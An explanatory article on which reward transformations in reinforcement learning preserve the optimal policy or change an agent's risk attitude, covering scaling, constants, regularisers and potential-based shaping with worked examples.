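# Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged, and which change an agent's attitude to risk

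## What does the agent maximise, and what does it mean to leave its best policy unchanged?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error from a numerical signal, called the reward. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, power systems and medical treatment. More recently, it has become a standard stage in training large language models, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) credits it with improving their instruction following, safety and reasoning. A standard agent tries to maximise its average total reward.

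People who train agents often change the reward. They divide it by a constant to keep the numbers in a convenient range, add small bonuses along the way, cut off extreme values, or apply a nonlinear function to the final score. Textbooks treat some of these changes as too harmless to discuss. Chen and colleagues, for example, put all rewards between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality". Other changes affect what the agent learns to do, often by changing its attitude to risk, so that it starts to prefer a safe result to a gamble with a higher average, or the other way round. To tell which changes are harmless, we need to define exactly what the agent maximises and what has to stay the same.

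### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action. In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. For a language model that answers mathematics questions, in the simplest version, the state is the question, the whole answer is one action, and the reward is 1 if a checker accepts the answer.

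A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and one complete run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the total reward collected in one episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward of the first step, r₁ is the reward of the second, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and rewards much further away than that hardly matter. If episodes always end after a limited number of steps, γ can also be 1, and the return is then the plain sum of the rewards.

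The return of a single episode is partly a matter of luck. The policy may choose at random, and the environment may respond at random. The expected return, which researchers write J(π) for a policy π, is the average of G over both kinds of chance. An optimal policy is one that makes J as large as possible. (Some papers also require an optimal policy to choose well in states that it never reaches, which makes no difference to J.)

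An environment is deterministic if the state and the action fix the next state and the reward, and stochastic otherwise. A random policy can get varying returns even in a deterministic environment, but an agent does not need one to do well, because every standard Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness. So if the environment is deterministic and the starting state is fixed, an agent can reach the highest possible expected return with no chance involved. In a stochastic environment it often cannot, and it then has to choose among lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each.

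### A sure 5, or 11 on the toss of a coin

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a small example of what the expected return leaves out. One policy reliably achieves a return of 5. Another achieves 11 with probability one half and otherwise 0. This decision process needs only one state and two actions, "safe" and "gamble", and the episode ends after either action.

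The safe action has an expected return of 5, and the gamble has an expected return of ½ × 11 + ½ × 0 = 5.5. A standard agent therefore gambles, although half the time it gets nothing. More generally, if it gambles with probability p, its expected return is 5(1 − p) + 5.5p = 5 + 0.5p, which rises with p, so the best policy is to gamble every time.

This calculation uses only the gamble's average, so the agent would value a sure 5.5 exactly as much as the gamble. Economists call that sure amount the gamble's certainty equivalent. An agent is risk-neutral if its certainty equivalents always equal the averages, risk-averse if they are lower, and risk-seeking if they are higher. These terms only have meaning relative to some scale, which here is the original return.

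Many people would take the 5. Skalse and Abate give a similar example with money. A 50 per cent chance of $2,000,000 has an average payoff of $1,000,000, yet most people would rather have $900,000 for certain. Passing the return through a suitable nonlinear function can make an agent choose the same way. This helps a designer who wants a cautious agent, but it is an unwanted side effect if the designer only meant to put the numbers in a more convenient form.

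### Three senses of "unchanged"

Suppose a designer replaces one reward function with another and leaves the environment unchanged. The minimum requirement is that both rewards have the same set of optimal policies. A stricter requirement is that both rank all policies in the same order by expected return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define both relations and point out that the second implies the first, but not vice versa.

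A change to the reward can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still reorder the other policies. If the agent in the example can also quit for a return of 0, the average returns are 5.5 for gambling, 5 for playing safe and 0 for quitting. If we then change the reward so that quitting earns 5 and playing safe earns 0, gambling every time is still the only optimal policy, but quitting now ranks above playing safe.

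Whether that matters depends on whether training reaches the best policy. In a small environment with known rules, exact methods can get as close to the optimum as one likes. Value iteration, for instance, repeatedly improves an estimate of how good each action is, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the agent is sure to reach the best policy, changes to the order of the policies below it don't matter.

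Agents in large environments mostly do not find the best policy. Skalse and Abate say in their work on Markovian rewards that finding it is typically out of reach for a robot, so the reward has to correctly rank the mediocre policies that training might produce. Suppose an agent has hardly ever tried the gamble and has no good estimate of its value, so in practice it is choosing between playing safe and quitting. The original reward steers it to the safe action and a return of 5. The altered reward steers it to quitting, which has a return of 0 under the original reward, even though both reward functions have the same best policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, likewise advise that preserving the whole order of policies may be prudent, because practical algorithms are not guaranteed to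 find the optimum.

The size of a change to the rewards is a poor guide to the damage it does. Multiplying every reward by a million leaves the order of policies unchanged. A tiny reward function and its negative are almost the same numerically, but they rank policies in exactly opposite order. For this reason, Skalse and Abate, in work on inverse reinforcement learning, constructed measures of distance between reward functions that are zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike. A small distance on these measures also limits how much an agent can lose, as measured by one reward function, when it trains on the other.

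Two reward functions can rank every policy in an environment the same way and still rank lotteries outside that environment differently. In the two-action example, raising the prize from 11 to 12 makes the gamble worth 6 on average, against 5 for the safe action. The ranking of policies doesn't change, because policies that gamble more often are still better. But suppose the chance of winning falls from 50 to 45 per cent. With the old prize the gamble is worth 0.45 × 11 = 4.95, so the agent should play safe. With the new prize it is worth 0.45 × 12 = 5.4, so the agent should gamble.

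The strongest sense of "unchanged" rules this out, because it requires the same preferences over all lotteries of trajectories, meaning all probability distributions over them. In the definition by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, an agent prefers lottery D₂ to lottery D₁ when D₂ has the higher expected return, and two reward functions are equivalent only if they give the same preference for every such pair. A designer doesn't need this condition if the reward will be used in only one fixed environment. The condition is useful when training in a simulator and deploying in the real world, where the transition probabilities are never quite the same, because two reward functions that agree on all lotteries from every starting state also rank policies alike under every transition rule.

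The order of individual outcomes contains much less information than preferences over lotteries. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, distinguish three things a designer might want a reward to express: a set of acceptable behaviours, an ordering of behaviours, and an ordering of trajectories. An ordering of trajectories ranks definite courses of events but does not show how much better one is than another. If the prize drops from 11 to 9, the outcomes stay in the same order, from nothing up to the prize, but the gamble now averages 4.5 and the agent should refuse it. Applying a strictly increasing function to the values of outcomes keeps their order but can change the best policy in a stochastic environment.

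### Four places where a change can enter

The effect of an alteration also depends on where in the calculation a designer applies it. If the designer applies a function f, such as a square root or a cap, to each step's reward, the agent maximises the average of f(r₀) + γf(r₁) + γ²f(r₂) + …. If the designer applies f to the episode's return, the agent maximises the average of f(G). If the designer applies f after averaging the returns, the agent maximises f(J). *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares these three objectives for agents that receive several rewards at once. If f is linear, a plain weighted sum, the same policy is optimal for all three. Otherwise, each may have a different optimal policy.

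Applying a function to each step's reward can change the best policy even in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent can earn 2 and then 2 in one episode, or 3 and then 0 in another. Without discounting, the returns are 4 and 3. Squaring the returns gives 16 and 9, so the first episode is still better. Squaring each reward before adding gives 8 and 9, so the second episode has the higher total.

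The right place depends on what the numbers represent. Mertens and colleagues illustrate the step reward with a car collision, where injury rises faster than the force of impact and many light bumps do not add up to one heavy crash. For the episode's return, they use a patient who goes through a treatment once and cares about its result, not the average over thousands of other patients. For the average, they use a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about its typical power consumption and delay.

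With a single reward, applying a strictly increasing f to the average J leaves the best policy unchanged, because J already ranks the policies and f keeps their order. With several rewards, scoring each episode can give a drastically different result from scoring the average. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) contains a case in which the policy with the better averages scores zero in every episode. The same thing happens if the score is the product of two rewards and a policy earns 4 of one and 0 of the other, with a coin flip deciding which. Its averages are 2 and 2, whose product is 4, but each episode scores 4 × 0 = 0. A policy that earns 1 of each every time has a lower product of averages, 1, but is better for anyone who gets only one episode, because it always scores 1.

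One problem can need a function in more than one of these places. Mertens and colleagues work through a month's schedule for three employees who handle toxic substances, with one damage curve for the daily dose and another for the monthly total. Their most skilled worker, on the most toxic task, takes in about 17.5 units a day, below the daily curve's midpoint of 25. Thirty such days come to about 525 units, above the monthly curve's midpoint of 400, so a schedule that looks acceptable day by day can be bad for the month.

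The last place is the signal that the learning algorithm uses to update the policy. Many algorithms make some actions more likely and others less so, in proportion to each action's advantage, which is how much better it did, or should do, than the policy's average in the same situation. A programmer can alter the advantages without changing the reward, the return or the average. Subtracting the same number from every advantage leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of the actions must sum to one and so the effect of a shared shift cancels out.

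According to *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), many implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm of this type) subtract the batch mean from the advantages in each batch and divide the result by the batch standard deviation. If the estimated advantages in a batch are 1, 2 and 6, subtracting their mean of 3 leaves −2, −1 and 3, so the update makes two actions less likely even though they did better than expected. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the direction of each batch's update, but it enlarges the updates from batches with little spread and shrinks those from batches with a lot. The average direction over many batches can therefore shift, even though the reward function has not changed.

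## When is it safe to rescale rewards or add a constant to them?

For a standard agent, multiplying every reward by a positive number a is always safe, but adding a constant b is safe only under a condition on the length of episodes. Together, these changes replace each reward r with ar + b, which is called a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example, since it changes the size of the degree and moves the zero but keeps hotter days hotter. In expected-utility theory, a utility function is likewise unique only up to such a transformation.

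Multiplication takes one line of algebra. The new return of an episode is

ar₀ + γar₁ + γ²ar₂ + … = a(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) = aG.

Multiplying every return by a also multiplies every average by a, so J(π) becomes aJ(π) for every policy π. With a = 100, the sure 5 becomes 500 and the gamble's average of 5.5 becomes 550, so the agent still gambles. The same argument applies to any lottery over trajectories, so the change passes even the strictest of the three tests. The number a has to be positive, because zero would make all policies equally good and a negative number would reverse their order. It also has to stay constant during training, but the running normalisers in many software libraries change it.

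Adding b to each step of an episode with T steps gives

G + b(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹).

If every episode has the same length, adding a constant b to each reward raises every policy's return by the same amount, so the order of policies does not change. Without discounting, that amount is bT, where T is the number of steps in an episode. If the task never ends and the discount factor γ is below 1, every policy gains b/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99 and b = 1.

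The best policy stays the same in these cases, but it can become harder to learn. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an endless loop through three states in which one transition gives a reward of 3 and the others give 0, so the average is 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The agent needs the differences between states and actions to choose well, and here the values differ by at most about 2 in 100, so a small relative error in an estimate can hide the differences. Subtracting the average reward from the reward at every step reduces the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

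The same researchers tested this with a queue of jobs. The agent has a limited number of servers and earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 for accepting a job, depending on its priority. They added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all rewards and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The five versions have the same best policy, yet the agent learned very differently in each. When the algorithm also estimated the average reward and subtracted it, the five learning curves were similar.

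One reason is that the agent's estimates usually start at zero. If a constant lifts all rewards well above zero, the first action the agent tries looks better than the untried ones, so it explores less. If a constant pushes all rewards below zero, the untried actions look better, so it explores more. Once the estimates have settled, the constant no longer matters. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), common selection rules, such as taking the action with the highest value, are unaffected by a constant that applies to every action in a state.

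### When the agent influences the length of the episode

Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step and earn 3, or take a ten-step detour that earns 0.1 per step, or 1 in total. Without discounting, the agent should finish at once. If the designer adds 0.5 to the reward for every step, finishing at once earns 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and the detour earns 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, so the agent should take the detour.

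Without discounting, adding b to every step's reward changes a policy's expected return from J to J + b × (expected episode length), so a positive b favors policies that make the episode last longer. In the example, the two routes are equally good when 3 + b = 1 + 10b, which gives b = 2/9. Any constant above about 0.22 makes the longer route better. This reversal happens even though the environment is deterministic.

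*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid in which the agent gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest path. If the designer adds a constant that makes the reward per step positive, the best policy avoids the goal forever. Naik and colleagues use the same kind of grid to explain why their method does not carry over to episodic tasks. The average reward is −1, so subtracting it leaves 0 on every step and makes all policies equally good.

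In pole balancing, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and gets a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, so the return is the number of steps. If a programmer subtracts the mean reward, which is exactly 1, every reward becomes 0 and the agent has no signal to learn from. Subtracting 1.1 instead makes every reward -0.1, so the best policy is to drop the pole immediately.

The designer could also have set up pole balancing as a task that never ends, where the pole returns to upright after each fall. The reward is −1 for a fall and 0 for every other step. With discounting, adding a constant b to every reward changes the value of every policy by b/(1 − γ), so the best policy still keeps the pole up. The version that ends teaches the same skill, but adding a constant there can change the best policy.

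Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless even if episode length varies, as long as the agent can't influence the length. If each episode stops at a random time regardless of what the agent does, the expected length is the same for every policy, and so is the expected total added. When the agent can influence the length, a designer may add a constant to change the objective on purpose. For example, without discounting, an agent that earns 1 for leaving a maze and nothing before that has no reason to hurry. Adding −0.01 to each step makes a ten-step escape worth 0.9 and a fifty-step escape worth 0.5.

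### Paying the constant after the end

The problem arises because researchers often treat the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0. Skalse and colleagues define terminal states this way. An episode with T steps is then an endless sequence of rewards, with zeros from step T onwards. A designer who adds b only to the rewards before the end has therefore not added b to every reward in the sequence.

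The repair is to add b to the zeros as well. The steps before the end then contribute b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), the steps after it contribute bγᵀ/(1 − γ), and the total is b/(1 − γ), whatever T is. Here is the earlier example with γ = 0.9 and b = 0.5:

| | Original return | 0.5 added until the end | 0.5 added for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish in one step | 3 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Ten-step detour | 0.65 | 3.91 | 5.65 |

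Adding 0.5 to each reward only until the episode ends still reverses the choice. Adding it forever raises both returns by 5 and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Adding a further γb/(1 − γ), here 4.5, to the last step's reward has the same effect, so a programmer doesn't have to simulate the endless steps. Without discounting, the endless sum would be infinite, but if the number of steps is limited, the programmer can add b to the return for each unused step. With a limit of ten steps and b = 0.5, the two routes have returns of 8 and 6.

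### Learned rewards have an arbitrary constant

Designers who write a reward by hand choose its zero, but when a program learns the reward from people's judgements, the data may not determine the zero. In the usual method, people compare two short clips of behaviour of equal length, and the program looks for rewards that tend to give the preferred clips a higher total. Adding c to every reward raises both totals by c times the length of the clip. Knox and colleagues point out that this leaves the difference between the totals unchanged, so the comparisons fit every value of c equally well. Yet if the agent can end episodes early, the best policy can depend on c. In their grid worlds with episodes of varying length, the usual method did catastrophically badly until they corrected for this. They suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often force all episodes to have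 the same length.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a related remedy, which is to make the task endless by adding transitions from the finished state to itself with a reward of 0. If some of the clips include these transitions, the comparisons show how the other rewards stand relative to zero, so the constant is no longer arbitrary.

Imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, has the same difficulty. In one popular family of methods, a classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns a reward for steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. If D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step is the expert's, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov,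 Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice of formula can matter more than the demonstrations.

In their example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. With the positive formula, a fully trained classifier gives a reward of about 0.3 for the step from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for the step to the goal, and almost nothing for going back from 2 to 1, which the expert never does. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.48, or about 0.77. Going back once before going to the goal earns about 1.06. If these rewards stayed fixed, an agent that moved back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever would earn about 15, so the best policy would never reach the goal.

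*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the effect of positive rewards survival bias and the effect of negative rewards termination bias, and recommends rewards that can take either sign. This removes the built-in push towards prolonging or ending episodes, but it may not be enough. Kostrikov and colleagues examined one such reward, log D − log(1 − D), and found that early in training the classifier easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from the demonstrations, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early. Their solution is to have the classifier score the finished state too, so that the agent learns from the demonstrations whether ending is desirable. They also tried replacing the endless rewards after the end with a single reward, as in the formula above, but training was much less stable.

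A bias of this sort can be mistaken for skill, because an agent that prolongs every episode will do well on any task that rewards survival. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for such algorithms, therefore includes a pair of tasks in which the agent can move between two states until time runs out or leave early. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in preference for long or short episodes will do well on one and badly on the other.

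### Rescaling under a regulariser

So far the agent has maximised its expected return and nothing else. In practice many algorithms add a regulariser, a term that rewards randomness or closeness to a reference policy. The number that sets its weight against the reward is the temperature, β. When engineers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the reference is usually the model as it was before this stage, and the objective for a given question is

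(average reward) − β × KL(π‖π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that the policy π produces, and it is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The optimal policy has an exact formula, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives for single answers:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

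The normaliser Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why the formula is right, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

β log Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is largest when the divergence from π* is zero, that is, when π = π*.

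The formula, which physicists know as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived policies of this form in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered them.

Multiplying all rewards by a turns exp(r/β) into exp(ar/β), which is the same as dividing the temperature β by a. Adding b to the reward of every answer multiplies each numerator and the normalizer Z by exp(b/β), so the constant cancels.

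Suppose the reference policy gives two answers with equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the optimal policy gives the better answer with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73. If we triple the rewards, this probability becomes e³/(e³ + 1) = 0.95, as if we had lowered the temperature to 1/3. If we instead add 10 to both rewards, the probability stays at 0.73. Without the regulariser, the optimal policy would give the better answer every time in all three cases.

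The scale matters more when the reference policy rarely gives the better answer. If it gives that answer 1 per cent of the time, the optimal policy at temperature 1 gives it 2.7 per cent of the time. Tripling the rewards raises this to 17 per cent, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99.6 per cent. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) explains that the optimal policy is the reference policy when the reward has no weight, and that it approaches maximising reward among the answers the reference policy can produce as the weight grows without limit.

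A constant cancels in this way if it is added once per episode. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same formula for whole trajectories, with the total reward in place of r(y). Adding a constant b to the reward at every step therefore multiplies the weight of a trajectory with T steps by exp(bT/β), which does not cancel if trajectories differ in length. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to pick the one-step route, with a return of 3, and the ten-step detour, with a return of 1. At temperature 1, the optimal policy picks the short route 88 per cent of the time. Adding 0.5 to the reward at each step reduces this to 8 per cent.

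Engineers can also change the effective scale without touching the rewards. In a reference reset, they pause training, make the current policy the new reference, and continue. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this have the same optimum as one round with the temperature divided by k. In the example of the two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of the better answer rises to 0.73 after one round, 0.88 after two and 0.95 after three. In experiments, the resets and the lower temperature led to matching scores on the learned reward used in training, but the resets did significantly better on the true reward, which the learned one only approximates. The formula gives the policy only at the optimum, and the two methods can produce policies of different quality on the way there.

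### Rewarding randomness

In robotics and games, the regulariser is more often the policy's entropy, the average of −log π over its actions, which is high when the policy spreads its choices widely. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) treats the reward scale and the temperature as one setting, because each is the reciprocal of the other. It stresses that the wrong scale can drastically reduce performance, although the scale does not change the optimum for a standard agent.

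When there are several steps, rescaling the rewards can change which states an agent with an entropy bonus should head for. Suppose an agent must choose between a room with one action, worth 2, and a room with ten actions, each worth 0. A standard agent enters the first room. At temperature 1, an agent with an entropy bonus enters the second, because choosing at random among the ten actions earns a bonus of log 10, about 2.3. Doubling the rewards raises the value of the first room to 4 and leaves the second at 2.3, so the agent switches to the first. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) analyses a control problem in which the entropy bonus draws the agent to the wrong state in this way. Any such error at temperature 1 also occurs at any other temperature if the designer multiplies the rewards by that temperature.

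The entropy bonus also makes episode length matter again. With four actions, a uniformly random policy earns a bonus of log 4, about 1.39, on every step at temperature 1, so longer episodes collect more. A designer could instead penalise the policy's divergence from a uniformly random one. This term is exactly log 4 lower per step than the entropy bonus, so a uniformly random policy would earn 0. The two regularisers have the same optimal policy if all episodes have the same length, but they may not if the agent can end an episode early.

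Haarnoja and colleagues dealt with the scale of the rewards by setting a minimum for the policy's randomness instead of fixing the temperature. Their algorithm maximises the expected return on condition that the policy's average entropy stays above a target, which the designer still has to choose, and it adjusts the temperature during training to meet that condition. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number does not change the solution, because it changes neither the order of policies by return nor which policies meet the condition. With this method, a four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours, and the same settings worked on all their simulated tasks. According to *Mind Your Entropy* (2025), automatic tuning is a key advance in the latest algorithms of this kind.

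Dividing by a typical value is another way to remove the scale, but the choice of value matters. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and a regulariser keeps it close to the recorded actions. Some algorithms divide the estimated values of actions by their average size, to balance them against the regulariser. Adding a constant to the rewards can upset this balance. If it raises the values of two actions from 1 and 2 to 101 and 102, dividing by about 100 shrinks the difference between them to about 0.01, and the regulariser dominates. Park, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, instead use the advantage, divided by its average size. In tasks that never end, this makes the update unaffected by scaling or constants. With one regulariser weight for all tasks, it raised their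 best average success rate from 29.5 to 49.3 per cent.

### Rescaling one reward in a sum

A regulariser makes the scale of the reward matter because the designer rescales one term of a sum and leaves the other alone. The same thing happens when a reward has several parts and only some are rescaled. Suppose a delivery robot earns points for speed and loses points for damage. A fast route earns 5 and loses 2, for a total of 3. A careful route earns 4 and loses 0.5, for a total of 3.5, so the careful route is better. Doubling both parts gives 6 and 7, so the careful route is still better. Doubling only the points for speed gives 8 for the fast route and 7.5 for the careful one, so the fast route becomes better. Adding a constant to one part has the same effect as adding it to the whole reward, because the total changes by the same amount.

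Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied a case in which the parts of the reward come from different sources. Several agents learn side by side, and each can reward or penalise the others to encourage cooperation. The paper's basic test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the paper's version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

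In one existing method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. For these payoffs, a token must be worth at least 1 to sustain cooperation, which is the value its designers used. Multiplying the payoffs by ten leaves the game a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same best choices for each player, but the token must then be worth at least 10. Altmann and colleagues found that another method, in which agents learn how much to reward each other, also achieved cooperation with the original payoffs and lost it when the payoffs grew. In their own method, agents exchange the differences between their rewards. These differences grow in proportion to the payoffs, and a constant added to every agent's reward cancels out, so the incentives don't need retuning.

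## Which bonuses can be added along the way, and is the list of harmless changes complete?

Rescaling rewards or adding a constant gives an agent no hint about what to do. Designers often want to give hints because the reward that matters may come long after the actions that earned it. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) mentions a soccer game in which players earn or lose points only after a goal. An agent makes many moves between goals and must work out which ones helped. A common remedy is reward shaping, which adds bonuses along the way for what looks like progress.

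Such bonuses can backfire. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning bonuses each time it headed towards the goal.

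In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a short row of states. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1 in total. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, going forward and back earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without bonuses.

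### A bonus that cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of three steps, the bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

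When the discounted bonuses are added up, the potential of each state in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term is zero at the end of a task if the designer gives every end state a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, it approaches zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The new return is then G − Φ(s₀), and the agent can't change Φ(s₀).

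This holds in every episode, not just on average, which matters again for agents that care about risk. All policies therefore lose the same amount, so their order stays the same. Klassen points out that a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best with the bonuses also falls 0.1 short without them, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

The proof by Ng and colleagues reaches the same result through the Bellman equation, in which the value Q(s, a) of an action equals its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Since the equation has only one solution, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so the differences between their values don't change,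 and neither do their advantages.

In a small maze, an agent starts three steps from the goal, each step has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. If the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, it is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. The bonus is then 1 for a step towards the goal and −1 for a step away.

| Route | Steps | Original return | Total of bonuses | New return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
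| Straight to the goal | 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| One step the wrong way first | 5 | −5 | 3 | −2 |
| Two steps into a dead end first | 7 | −7 | 3 | −4 |

Every route gains 3, but the agent can now recognise a mistake at once, because a step in the right direction earns 0 and a step in the wrong direction earns −2. This works well because the potential of each state equals the best return the agent can still get from there. Lu and colleagues show that with such a potential an agent needs to look only at the expected immediate reward. Finding those values amounts to solving the task, so a designer rarely knows them in advance and in practice aims for a good approximation. A poor potential doesn't change the best policy, but it can send the agent the wrong way for a long time before it finds that policy.

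Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress per move, so they used minus the distance divided by 0.8 as the potential, and also tried half that value. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended on the number of subgoals reached. If the whole task takes about 40 steps, their formula gives −36 at the start, −28 after one flag and −4 after all four, so each flag adds a bonus of 8.

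Discounting makes individual bonuses look odd. With γ = 0.9 and the same potential, an agent that bumps into a wall three steps from the goal earns 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 for staying in place. If it does this forever, it collects 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. Walking to the goal earns bonuses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which are worth 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3 after discounting, so the bonus for staying in place is just large enough to make the totals equal.

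According to a result by Eric Wiewiora that Lu and colleagues cite, shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as a particular choice of starting estimates. Adding a constant to the reward increases or decreases exploration in every state, whereas a potential lets the designer adjust exploration state by state.

### What the end states must have

The condition on the end states is easy to overlook, but breaking it can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two end states, the first with a reward of 100 and the second with none. The designer gives the first a potential of 10 and the second a potential of 1000. Moving to the first then earns 100 + 10γ, and moving to the second earns 1000γ. At γ = 0.9, this is 109 against 900. The agent makes the wrong choice whenever γ is above 10/99, or about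 0.1.

Dropping the bonus on the last step doesn't solve the problem, because the bonuses then add up to γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1}) − Φ(s₀), which favors second-to-last states with high potential. The designer has to keep the last bonus and calculate it with the end state's potential set to zero. Grześ adds that an "end state" is any state in which an episode stops, including one where a time limit cuts it off. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

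Suppose the maze has a time limit of two steps. An agent that walks towards the goal gets a bonus of 1 for the move from distance 3 to distance 2. Its last bonus is 0 − (−2) = 2, because the state where time runs out now has a potential of zero. An agent that walks away gets −1 and then 0 − (−4) = 4. Both collect 3, because the second agent's larger last bonus makes up for its smaller first one. Without discounting, the end states could have any other potential, as long as they all share it and every episode ends. With discounting, a shared potential C adds γᵀC, which depends on the length T of the episode, so only zero works.

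This also explains the problem with constants in the previous section. Skalse and Abate note that adding a constant is a special case of potential-based shaping. If every state has the potential −b/(1 − γ), the bonus for each step is γΦ − Φ = b. In a task that ends, the constant can change the best policy because the end states have a non-zero potential. Setting the end potential to zero turns the last bonus into b/(1 − γ), which is b + γb/(1 − γ). This is the same correction to the last reward as before.

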